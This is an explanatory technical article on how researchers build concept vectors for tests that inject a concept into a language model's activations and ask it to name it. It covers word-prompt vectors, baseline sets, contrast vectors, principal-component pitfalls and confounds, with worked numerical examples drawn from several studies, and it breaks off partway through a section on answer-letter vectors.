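# How concept vectors are built for tests that inject a concept and ask a language model to name it

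## What an injection test measures and why the vector matters

In an injection test, a researcher adds a vector to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, then asks a model what concept the vector stands for. The researcher chose the concept beforehand, so they can check the reply against it. There is no such check in ordinary conversation. Language models learn from text full of people describing their own thoughts, so they can describe an inner state fluently whether or not the description is accurate.

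The added vector is a *concept vector*, a direction in the model's activations that the experimenter labels with a concept. Experimenters can make one in several ways, and two methods can give different vectors for the same concept. What a correct answer shows depends on the method.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model (anyone can download its parameters), has 62 layers. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The stream encodes little more than the token at that position at the first layer, but by the last layer it encodes the model's prediction of the next token.

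To predict the next token, the model rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding* W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The *logit lens* applies W_U to the residual stream from a middle layer instead, to show which tokens score highest there. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is roughly true near the end of the model and much less so near the beginning.

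An *injection* changes the residual stream at a chosen layer and a chosen set of token positions:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the concept vector and α is the *strength*. Anthropic researchers write the operation this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The injection doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights. Strengths from different experiments are not comparable, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. One group reports its best results at a strength of 4 in a single layer, and another uses 20 across 22 layers.

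Layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, so some of the injected vector can survive to the end. If the later layers did not respond to it at all, then, leaving the rescaling aside, the logits would change from W_U h to W_U h + αW_U v, and the tokens whose logits v raises most would become more likely. A vector labelled "bread" might therefore produce the word "bread" without the model interpreting the concept, which is called *word leakage*.

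### One trial

The standard version of the test comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 29 October 2025. The paper covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1.

For the concept "dust", the experimenter gives Opus 4.1 the prompt "Tell me about dust." and records the residual stream at the last token before the reply. The experimenter then gets the dust vector by subtracting from this recording the average of the recordings made with 100 other words in place of "dust".

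The test is a fresh conversation whose prompt does not contain the word "dust." The first user message introduces an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and explains that half the trials will contain an injected thought and half will be controls. The experimenter fills in the model's first reply, "Ok." The user then asks, "Trial 1: Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues at every later token, including those in the model's answer, in the same layer that supplied the vector. At an injection strength of 2, Opus 4.1 replied that a sense of "dust" felt artificially prominent in its processing and that it seemed to detect an injected thought about dust.

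Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A success has to meet four conditions:

- the reply answers the question affirmatively;
- it identifies the injected concept, or something closely related;
- it claims to have detected a thought before it brings up the concept;
- it is coherent.

The condition on order excludes trials in which the model says the word first and then explains it. Lindsey gives an example in which "amphitheaters" was injected at a later layer. The model denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state as normal, said "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. The trial counts as a failure because anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

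Lindsey tried 50 words at a range of layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 met all four conditions about 20% of the time. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With weaker injections, the model mostly denied detecting a thought. With stronger ones, the concept took over the reply. The "vegetables" vector, for example, produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought.

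These figures are imprecise. Twenty per cent of 50 trials is ten replies, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting from a search tends to inflate the result. Zero in 100 still allows a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Still, the gap between injected and control trials is too large to be due to chance. Lindsey also added the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs. The model did not say yes more often, so the injection does not simply make it more likely to agree.

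Open-weight models show the effect too, though the published rates measure different things. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 500 vectors by Lindsey's method. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection on about 39% of injected trials at strength 4 and on none of the controls. This rate counts every claim of detection, whatever concept the model named, so it does not mean that Gemma outperformed Opus 4.1. At strength 2, the model claimed an injection on 10.8% of trials, but it both claimed an injection and named the concept on only 4.6% of trials.

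In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a harder version of the task. They injected the vector during the first turn and removed it before asking the question, so only the model's stored record of that turn could carry the information. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. A low rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

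### Detection, identification and forced identification

The question in Lindsey's prompt has two parts, and a model can get one right without the other. *Detection* is reporting that something was injected. *Identification* is naming the injected concept correctly. In a third measure, *forced identification*, the experimenter starts the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and the model finishes the sentence, so the model doesn't decide whether to report an injection. Macar and colleagues define the rates as follows.

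| Measure | Share of trials in which | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | the reply claims an injection | concept injected |
| False positive rate | the reply claims an injection | nothing injected |
| Introspection rate | the reply claims an injection and names the concept | concept injected |
| Forced identification rate | the reply names the concept | concept injected, claim of detection supplied |

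A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, before the training that turns it into an assistant, reported an injection on around 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of controls.

Identification is easier to explain away than detection. Macar and colleagues point out that adding a "bread" direction late in the model would unsurprisingly make it output the token "bread". Detection requires the model to answer "yes", which a vector that only promotes "bread" does not directly cause. It might do so indirectly, if the model says yes because that lets it talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by changing the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about the injected concept whichever answer it gave. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

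A model can be much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and gave no false reports when nothing was injected, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. With the same kind of injection, it named the concept in 8.7% of trials when simply asked for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar gap in large open-weight models, which could often detect that something was off but then made up what it was.

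Forced identification produces high scores, partly because the model can't decline to answer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports an example with two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. The experimenters injected "lightning", wrote the start of the model's answer as a claim of detection ending in an opening quotation mark, and looked at the next token. Both models ranked "lightning" first. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Across all the concepts tested, the injected word ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. The injection determined the answer, but because the experimenters wrote the claim of detection themselves, the result doesn't show whether either model would have reported an injection unprompted.

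These tests also need to account for the model's default answer. When Anthropic's researchers supplied the claim of detection to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and injected nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". A correct "elephant" in such a test is therefore much weaker evidence that the model identified the injected concept than a correct "lightning".

### Two kinds of reader

So far the *reader*, the model that has to name the concept, has been the injected model itself. The reader can also be a *verbalizer*, a model trained to describe activation vectors in words. The verbalizer in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answers a question about vectors injected at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The verbalizer in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gets a single injected direction and a fixed instruction that ends "The target concept is:".

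A verbalizer's task measures only identification, not detection, because it presupposes that there is a vector to describe. The verbalizer has also been trained on many vectors with known descriptions. If it answers "dust", that shows a trained decoder can recover "dust" from the vector, but not that the model that produced the activations could have reported it. An injected model may also fail to name a concept that a verbalizer can easily identify. Naming the concept is easier for both when the vector contains the target word in readable form.

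### What the experimenter knows about the vector

The experimenter knows how the vector was made, including which prompts went in, which layer the recording came from, and what was subtracted. The label "dust", which is treated as the right answer, summarizes that procedure and may not fully describe what the vector does inside the model.

One limitation Lindsey lists is that the vectors "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend". It is difficult to determine exactly what a vector means to a model. To address this, Lindsey suggests running more varied experiments, with different strategies for obtaining the vectors.

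Lindsey's examples show that a label may not fully describe its vector. The "all caps" vector came from a prompt in capital letters minus a control prompt, and Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as related to loudness or shouting. That seems a fair reading, and perhaps describes the vector better than the label does, but a strict grader would mark it wrong because it doesn't mention capital letters. The dust vector comes from the moment just before the model starts talking about dust, so it may encode an intention to say the word as well as the concept.

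Later work from Anthropic suggests that naming may depend on only a small part of the vector. For each token in the vocabulary, *Verbalizable Representations* computes a direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers split each vector made by Lindsey's method into a part built from 16 of these token directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but in a forced identification test it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure token direction did when the injections were matched in size. The remainder rarely did so, even at strengths several times higher. A correct answer in such a test is therefore mostly evidence about the small part of the vector tied to words, and the experimenter can infer little about the rest from the label.

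Most vectors in these tests are built in one of three ways. A *word-prompt vector*, such as the one for "dust", is the activation from a prompt that names the word, minus the average activation over prompts that name other words. A *contrast vector*, such as the one for "all caps", is the difference between activations on texts that express a concept and activations on texts that do not. An *SAE feature vector* is the output direction of one unit in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units at a time. An SAE feature is labeled only after someone has looked at what makes the unit respond.

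## Vectors from prompts that name the word

An experimenter can make hundreds of word-prompt vectors in the same way, by putting different words into one template sentence. Lindsey turned to them for this reason after starting with hand-made pairs of texts, such as the pair used to make the "all caps" vector. More pairs were hard to produce in a controlled way, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, when they process the same text.

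### The recipe

The steps that gave the dust vector work for any concept c. Let h_c be the recording at the last token of "Tell me about {word}." with c in the slot. In Lindsey's format this token is the colon after the label that opens the assistant's turn. Let μ_X be the average recording over the *baseline set* X, the list of other words. Then

v_c = h_c − μ_X

The subtraction matters because a recording such as h_bread reflects much more than bread. It also reflects that a user has asked for something, that the reply is about to begin, and that the reply should explain a topic. All of this is roughly the same for every word, so h_c is roughly s + m_c, where s is the shared part and m_c is the part due to the word. The baseline average contains the same s, which cancels:

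v_c ≈ m_c − m̄_X

Here m̄_X is the average of the word parts over the baseline set. The vector labelled "bread" therefore represents how bread differs from the average baseline word, so experimenters who use different baseline lists get different vectors.

Reversing the sign gives a vector that points from bread towards the average word, which has no obvious meaning. Lindsey injected reversed vectors at strength 4, and they worked about as well as ordinary ones at making Opus 4.1 report an injection. The words it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

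The formula returns a vector for any word, so the experimenter needs separate evidence that the vector represents the concept. Lindsey's evidence was that a strong enough injection makes the model's replies drift towards the word. But a vector for "bread" that only raised the logit of "bread" would have the same effect. The formula also returns vectors for an untrained network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) computed concept vectors separately at each stage of a model's training, starting from random weights, where a vector can reflect only which tokens were in the prompt.

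### Where to record

These models compute the vector at each position only from the token there and the tokens before it, so the recording position limits what the concept vector can contain.

Lindsey recorded h_c at the last prompt token, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the same method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) also use it in *Steering Awareness*, where they trained seven open-weight models to report injections. The last token is the same for every word, so before the first layer h_c is also the same and v_c is zero. Anything v_c contains about bread in later layers has come from the word's own position through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions.

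At this point the model needs the topic of its reply, some facts about that topic, and perhaps the opening words. If the reply is likely to begin "Bread is", the later layers will also contain a prediction of the token "Bread". A vector from this position plausibly combines the meaning of the word with a plan to talk about it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) recorded activations at the noun in the prompt "tell me something about {noun}". They wanted to test whether models can distinguish an injection from a prompt that pushes them towards a topic. At the noun, the model has not yet processed the end of the request, and the reply is still a few tokens away. In early layers, the residual stream there encodes little more than the token, so the vector should mostly carry the word's spelling. Later layers may have added meaning.

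Rubin and colleagues also recorded activations at the word's own tokens, but in the prompt "Here is a word: c". This prompt contains no request for an explanation, so the model should be less likely to prepare one. Their experiment did not require meaningful vectors, because the model only had to identify which of nine sentences they had injected a vector into. Half of the trials used random directions.

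When a word spans several tokens, both groups average over them. If the tokenizer splits "xylophones" into three tokens, a third of the average comes from the first token, where the model has not yet processed the other two and the word could still turn out to be a different one.

Another option is to let the model answer and average its activations over the tokens it generates. A description of bread contains the word "bread", probably several times, along with words such as "flour" and "oven". The average plausibly represents the topic and its vocabulary. It also includes many positions where the model was about to write one of those words.

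| Study | Prompt | Recording position | Layer | Baseline set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | "Tell me about {word}." | last prompt token | about two-thirds of the way through, at best | 100 nouns, concrete and abstract |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | "Tell me about {concept}" | last prompt token | about two-thirds of the way through | 152 everyday nouns |
| Singh and colleagues | "tell me something about {noun}" | the noun's tokens | 2 to 8, in the best settings | the 32 nouns under test |
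| Rubin and colleagues | "Here is a word: c" | the word's tokens | 0, in the main comparison | 99 words |

Position and layer vary together across these studies. The two groups that recorded activations at the word got their main results from vectors in the first few layers, where spelling should dominate, while the last-token vectors come from deep in the model. Singh and colleagues' best setting for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. If their "justice" vector and Lindsey's produced different behaviour, the cause could be the position, the layer or the model.

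### Evidence about what the vectors contain

Most of the evidence concerns last-token vectors, and in particular whether they contain a plan to say the word.

One of Lindsey's experiments fits that idea. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey injected the word's vector over the earlier sentence. Injecting the vector after the planted reply had no similar effect. Lindsey remarks that the first result is especially plausible because the vectors come from a context in which the model is about to talk about the concept. But a vector that carries only the meaning of "bread" might work as well, by making "bread" seem like a natural reply. To tell these explanations apart,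 an experimenter would need a second "bread" vector, from a prompt that doesn't call for a reply about bread.

Another experiment suggests that the vectors contain more than a plan to say the word, because they also have something in common with the model's activations when it represents the word without saying it. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As the models wrote, their activations matched the aquariums vector more closely than they matched the vectors for other words. In Opus 4.1 this match faded to the level of the other words by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models the match lasted into the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as closer to an impulse to say the word.

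Some replies also suggest that the vectors encode meaning. After an injection of "secrecy", Opus 4.1 described a thought about "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" and never used the word. A vector that encoded only the spelling would not obviously produce that description. However, Lindsey chose this single reply as an illustration, and a vector can raise the logits of related words as well as those of the injected word.

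Because the recordings come from text, an injected vector might also act like an extra word in the prompt. Lindsey tested this by injecting a word's vector over an unrelated sentence and asking the model, in separate trials, to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. At moderate strengths in the right layers, Opus 4.1 could do both, so the injection did not replace the text or add a word to it.

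A vector could contain a plan to say its word even if that plan doesn't explain how the model detects the injection. Lindsey's prompt that let the model talk about any concept, whatever its answer, helps test whether such a plan explains detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds a harsher version, in which the prompt rewards detection but penalizes the model for mentioning any concept. Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, so a plan to say "bread" is an unlikely reason for the "yes". The plan could still help the model name the word. Lindsey concedes this for a simpler prompt, "What are you thinking about?", where an impulse to talk about the word would be enough for a correct answer.

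The claims about vectors recorded at the word itself are based mainly on how transformers work, not on measurements of those vectors. A direct test would record a vector for "bread" at each position, in the same layer of the same model, and give all the vectors to the same reader.

### What the baseline set adds to every vector

Suppose the experimenter keeps the recordings h_c but replaces the baseline set X with another set, X′. The new vector is

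v′_c = h_c − μ_X′ = v_c + (μ_X − μ_X′)

The term in brackets does not depend on c. Changing the baseline set therefore adds the same vector to every concept vector.

For example, suppose a model has only two coordinates, concreteness and food. The recording is (4, 5) for bread and (0, 0) for justice. The set X contains concrete words and has mean (4, 1). The set X′ mixes concrete and abstract words and has mean (2, 1).

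| Concept | Recording | Vector with X | Vector with X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | (4, 5) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) |
| justice | (0, 0) | (−4, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Replacing X with X′ shifts both vectors by (2, 0). The words in X are on average as concrete as bread, so with X the bread vector points only towards food. With X′ it also points towards concreteness, which turns it by about 27 degrees. The justice vector turns by only about 13 degrees, but its length falls from 4.1 to 2.2, so at the same strength α the injection of justice is about half as large as with X.

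Rubin and colleagues scale every vector to length one, as do Singh and colleagues for all their models except Gemma 3. Scaling removes the difference in length but not the change in direction. It also means that the baseline no longer shifts every concept by the same amount. Fonseca Rivera and Africa deliberately leave their vectors at their original length, so a word far from the baseline average gets a larger injection than a word close to it.

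The choice of baseline doesn't change the difference between two concept vectors, because μ_X cancels. Bread minus justice is (4, 5) with either baseline. The baseline does change what the concept vectors have in common. If C is the set of concepts under test, the average of their vectors is μ_C − μ_X, which is close to zero when the baseline words resemble the test words. When they do not, every concept vector contains this average as a shared component, and a reader might respond to it instead of to the concept.

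It matters much less whether the baseline set includes the concept itself. If c is one of the n words in X, subtracting the average of all n words gives a vector in the same direction as subtracting the average of the other n − 1, but (n − 1)/n times as long. For a list of 100 words, it is 1% shorter.

### The baseline sets in use

Lindsey's 100 words are mostly plural nouns for concrete things, such as "gondolas", "geodes" and "hammers", but some are abstract, such as "justice", "patience" and "courage". Seven are foods. "Butterflies" appears twice, which should make little difference. The 50 words in the main experiment are similar in kind and don't overlap with this list, so the vectors for those 50 words should share only a small leftover component.

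Lindsey also tested other categories, including famous people, countries and verbs. If the baseline was the same list of common nouns, every vector for a person contains a component for being a named person. An answer such as "a historical figure" could then come from that component alone, without the part that distinguishes Marie Curie from Napoleon.

The list in *Steering Awareness* is much more uniform. Its 152 entries are furniture, clothes, tools, materials, parts of buildings, 20 foods and 20 landscape words such as "river" and "soil", with no abstract nouns. But the 500 concepts on which Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models include verbs, adjectives, emotions and 90 words from other languages. Most of the training vectors therefore push the model away from everyday English nouns, and a model could learn to report an injection whenever it detects that push. The control with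 random vectors does not rule this out, because random vectors lack that push.

Their results for separate groups of words make it unlikely that the push explains everything. In the trained Gemma 2 9B, detection at strength 4 was 95.0% for ten everyday nouns such as "violin" and "sandwich", whose vectors should contain little of the push, and 93.3% for fifteen abstract words such as "justice" and "infinity". The groups are small and both rates are close to the maximum, so this comparison could miss a modest effect of the baseline.

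Singh and colleagues subtract the average over the same 32 nouns that they inject, so before scaling their vectors add up to zero and have no common component. About three-quarters of the nouns are abstract or name fields and activities, such as "democracy", "vagueness" and "economics". Subtracting their average therefore removes much of what "justice" shares with other abstract words, all of which would remain after subtracting an average of household objects. Both procedures produce a vector labeled "justice", but the answer "something abstract" would describe a large part of the vector made with household objects and much less of the one made with Singh and colleagues' nouns.

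### Would another list give the same answers?

Suppose a model correctly names "bread" after an injection of h_bread − μ_X, but fails when the experimenter replaces X with 100 entirely different words and repeats the trial. The first success then depended partly on the original words in X.

If the model still succeeds with a second baseline list, the choice of list may still matter, because both lists could share the property that makes the test work. Lindsey, Fonseca Rivera and Africa, and Singh and colleagues all use lists of English nouns, so success with all three would not show whether the result depends on subtracting what English nouns have in common. Baseline lists of verbs, personal names or Japanese words would help settle this.

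When word lists are drawn at random from the same pool, the choice of words matters less as the lists grow. The typical distance between the averages of two independent lists of n words is √(2/n) times the typical distance of a single word from the pool's average. For 100 words, this is about 14% of the length of a typical concept vector, and in a space with many dimensions, switching lists turns the vector by only about 8 degrees. For 32 words, the figures are 25% and 14 degrees.

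The reply fails when experimenters draw their lists from different kinds of words. A longer list of household objects reduces sampling error, which makes the average for household objects more precise, but it doesn't move that average towards the average for nouns in general.

Some evidence suggests that detection does not need a baseline set. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes trials that inject the difference between two concept vectors, which cancels μ_X. Both directions, A minus B and B minus A, triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs made from concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected, and in 3.2% of pairs made from concepts that it usually missed. The model can therefore detect vectors that don't depend on the baseline. These trials can't show whether it can also name concepts without a baseline, since the difference between two concepts has no single correct name.

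The choice of baseline matters more when comparing kinds of words. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, with every category injected at strength 2. If the baseline was the mostly concrete list, abstract words lie further from its average, which alone may make their vectors longer, like the justice vector in the two-coordinate example. Part of the advantage could then come from stronger injections. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined vector length as an explanation for which concepts Gemma detects and rejected it. That result is for a different model and covers only detection, whereas Lindsey's score also required the model to name the concept correctly.

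For the direct test, an experimenter who has kept the recordings h_c needs only the average for a second list, μ_X′. Adding μ_X − μ_X′ to each existing vector gives the new one, and rescaling the new vector to the old one's length keeps the size of the injection fixed. Any change in the model's answers would then come from the change in direction.

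## Vectors from the difference between contrasting texts

Word-prompt vectors, which are made by putting a word into a template, don't work for some concepts. The prompt "Tell me about capital letters." makes capital letters the topic, but the model isn't reading text written in capitals. Lindsey made the "all caps" vector from a pair of contrasting texts instead.

### The mean difference

Let P be a set of texts that express a concept and N a set of texts that do not. The experimenter runs every text through the model, records an activation h from the same layer each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

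v = (1/|P|) Σ h_p − (1/|N|) Σ h_n

The first sum runs over the texts p in P and the second over the texts n in N. If the texts come in matched pairs, v is also the average difference within pairs. A word-prompt vector is the special case in which P contains one prompt and N contains the prompts for the baseline words.

As with word-prompt vectors, whatever the two sides have in common on average cancels. Everything else stays:

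v = c + b + e

Here c is the difference due to the concept, b is any other difference that is consistent across the whole set (a *confound*), and e is random variation from the particular texts. The formula gives only their sum, so the experimenter has to keep b small by choosing the texts well.

### One pair or twenty sentences

Common versions of this method for controlling models include Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which averages the differences over many pairs (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

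Lindsey built the "all caps" vector from one pair of texts, recording both activations at the last prompt token, as with the word-prompt vectors. Lindsey calls the examples made this way "intentionally cherry-picked" because the prompts and strengths were not chosen at random, but adds that good examples were not especially hard to find. These examples show that a vector from a single pair can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

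Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used 20 sentences on each side for each of five abstract concepts. A language model wrote the sentences, starting from a few of Lindsey's examples. Hahami and colleagues then injected the vectors into Llama 3.1 8B to test, among other things, whether it could tell which sentence had received an injection. In each of these pairs, something besides the concept differs:

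| Concept | Positive sentence | Negative sentence | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| betrayal | "He betrayed my trust." | "He respected my trust." | harm against goodwill; a form of the target word |
| recursion | "Recursion continues until the base case is met." | "The loop stops after one step." | the target word; length |
| Fibonacci numbers | "The spiral follows the Fibonacci ratio." | "The spiral has equal spacing." | part of the target name |
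| appreciation | "You did an amazing job." | "You did an average job." | enthusiasm |
| shutdown | "You are about to be shut down." | "You are not about to be shut down." | negation |

Hahami and colleagues averaged the activations over every token of the prompt, not just the last one, so the words in the sentences enter the vector directly. If "recursion" appeared in 5 of the 20 positive sentences and in none of the negative ones, the vector would contain about a quarter of what the word would contribute if it appeared in all 20. In the "shutdown" pair, the words "shut down" occur in both the positive and negative sentences and largely cancel, but the vector also points away from "not".

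Close matching can also remove part of the concept. Another "betrayal" pair contrasts "My friend revealed my secret to everyone." with "My friend kept my secret safe." Both sentences involve friendship, secrets and trust, which are part of what betrayal means, so the subtraction removes much of that meaning. The resulting vector may be closer to harm than to betrayal, and a model that answers "harm" could describe it accurately and still get no credit.

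### Principal components

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contrasted the prompt "Please talk about c.", where c is the concept, with "Please talk about anything." The first prompt names the concept, so their vectors have a lot in common with word-prompt vectors whose baseline is the single word "anything". They made many pairs from these two prompts by adding varied openings to the assistant's reply, and extracted each vector with the software library repeng.

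vgel, in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, explains the library's method. For an honesty vector, the two prompts ask the model to play an honest person and an untruthful person. About 300 simple facts, cut off after each successive token, supply the openings: "The", "The Earth" and so on. Each opening appears once with each prompt. The library records the activation at the last token, subtracts the negative from the positive in each pair, and takes the first *principal component* of the differences instead of their average.

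The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most. A direction and its opposite capture the same variation, so the calculation doesn't determine the sign. The experimenter has to check that the vector points toward the positive texts, and reverse it if it doesn't. In vgel's example, adding a "happy" vector made the model call being an AI "absolutely fantastic", and subtracting it produced a reply about feeling worthless. If an injection test for "happy" used the wrong sign, a model that correctly named sadness would be marked wrong.

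The component also has length one by convention, while a mean difference keeps its own length, so their strengths are not comparable.

A more serious difference is that standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the points. Suppose the model has only two coordinates, the first for cats and the second for the opening of the reply, and two pairs of texts give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), which points in the cat direction. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose principal component is (0, 1). This component is zero in the cat coordinate because both differences had the same value there and varied only in the coordinate for the opening.

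bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, found this failure in one of the library's modes. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts went through a list of baseline words. At every layer, the resulting vector lay along exactly the same line as the principal component of the negative prompts alone. Vectors from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the mean difference. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) bamdad limits this finding to contrasts with a fixed positive prompt, but also reports that the library's calculation uses unseeded random numbers. For weak or abstract concepts, two runs on identical data gave vectors with a similarity of 0.52 to 0.90.

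To avoid losing the mean, the experimenter can center each pair on its own midpoint. The two pairs in the cat example then become (2, 0.5) with (−2, −0.5), and (2, −0.5) with (−2, 0.5). These four points average to zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing, and their principal component is (1, 0), the cat direction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe their activation pairs as centered, which fits this method. They also averaged their results over ten random seeds and checked that the "cat" vector made the model talk about cats, which a vector for reply openings would not have done.

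### Why more examples do not remove a confound

With n independent texts per side, the noise e is proportional to 1/√n, so increasing n from 1 to 20 divides it by √20, or about 4.5. Adding texts does not change the confound b, which is the same in every pair.

For example, suppose c has length 3, b has length 2, and the noise has length 4.5 when n = 1. Suppose also that all three are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

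| Texts per side | Length of noise | Length of confound | Angle between v and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 59° |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2 | 37° |
| 2,048 | 0.1 | 2 | 34° |
| unlimited | 0 | 2 | 34° |

The first 20 texts bring most of the improvement, and the remaining 34 degrees come from the confound alone. Twenty sentences from one language model may provide less information than 20 independent ones, because the model is likely to repeat phrasings.

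Comparing vectors from two halves of the texts doesn't reveal a confound either, since both halves contain it. bamdad's 0.98 shows that the mean difference is stable, but a vector that mostly encoded length could be just as stable if the positive texts were all longer than the negative ones.

Differences in style or grammar between the two sets of texts can easily act as confounds. If the positive texts are chatty and the negative ones formal, the vector gains a component for register, and if one set is questions and the other statements, it gains one for syntax. vgel made a vector for being "high on psychedelic drugs" and found that "sober" was a poor opposite because it brought in alcohol. The final version used "sober from psychedelic drugs", which keeps the two phrases parallel but also removes some of the drug topic from the vector.

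### Building contrasts automatically

Writing matched texts by hand for hundreds of concepts is hard. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated the work with prompts based on the word game Hangman. To make a vector for "bank", the positive prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account". The negative prompt gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggest "treasury". The shared clues should cancel, leaving what distinguishes a bank from a treasury.

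The pipeline starts with 15 target nouns and looks up related words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The language model GPT-4o discards synonyms and words from other fields, then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters reduce these to about 130:

- A lexical filter drops any pair whose clues include either word, a variant such as "teaching" for "teacher", a near-synonym, or a generic word such as "thing". It also drops pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
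- GPT-4o checks that the clues fit the right words and that the two lists match in style and difficulty.
- A simple classifier has to be able to tell positive from negative lists using the model's activations.
- A final step merges near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues measured steering, which is whether an injection changes how the model completes a sentence. GPT-4o scored the completions from 0 to 2. For sentences that normally lead to the related word, such as "The government moved public reserves to the", the clue vectors scored 0.66 on average in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors made by subtracting the model's input embeddings for the two words (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer) scored 0.21. The clue vectors also did much less damage to the model's output on unrelated sentences. Still, an average of 0.66 out of 2 means many completions did not move fully to the target word.

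The comparison with CAA is more demanding. For a refusal vector, CAA took its contrasts from multiple-choice questions, while Wang and colleagues used clue lists for "refusal" against "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". On harmful requests, refusal scored 0.46 without steering, 1.36 with CAA and 1.66 with the clue vector. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the scores were 0.08, 0.58 and 0.28, in the same order. Honesty vectors showed the same pattern. Cleaner contrasts could plausibly explain the clue vector's advantage, but that vector also averages over three opposites, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing confounds.

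Of the four filters, the classifier mattered most. Removing it lowered the average score on sentences that already suggest the target word from 1.28 to 0.84, while removing the lexical filter lowered it to 1.18. But the classifier only checks that the model represents the two lists differently. A confound also makes the lists easier to tell apart, so this filter favors lists that differ strongly, even if they differ in more than the target concept.

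The choice of negative words also changes the vector a great deal. For "bank", "clinic" and "guilt", vectors built for the same target against different related words had cosine similarities of around 0.3 to 0.4, which means they were about 66 to 73 degrees apart. By comparison, switching between random baseline lists of 100 similar words should turn a word-prompt vector by only about 8 degrees.

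These vectors may still encode the target word. The clues never name it, but the prompt asks the model to guess it, and the recording comes from the last token, where the model may be about to answer "bank". Wang and colleagues didn't ask a reader to name the vectors, so their scores can't show how much the vectors encode the upcoming answer.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

A contrast vector can mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, even when the texts match almost perfectly. Gao, Peng and colleagues showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Each prompt described a case, offered the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:".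 They recorded activations at that point and computed mean differences from up to 2,048 pairs.

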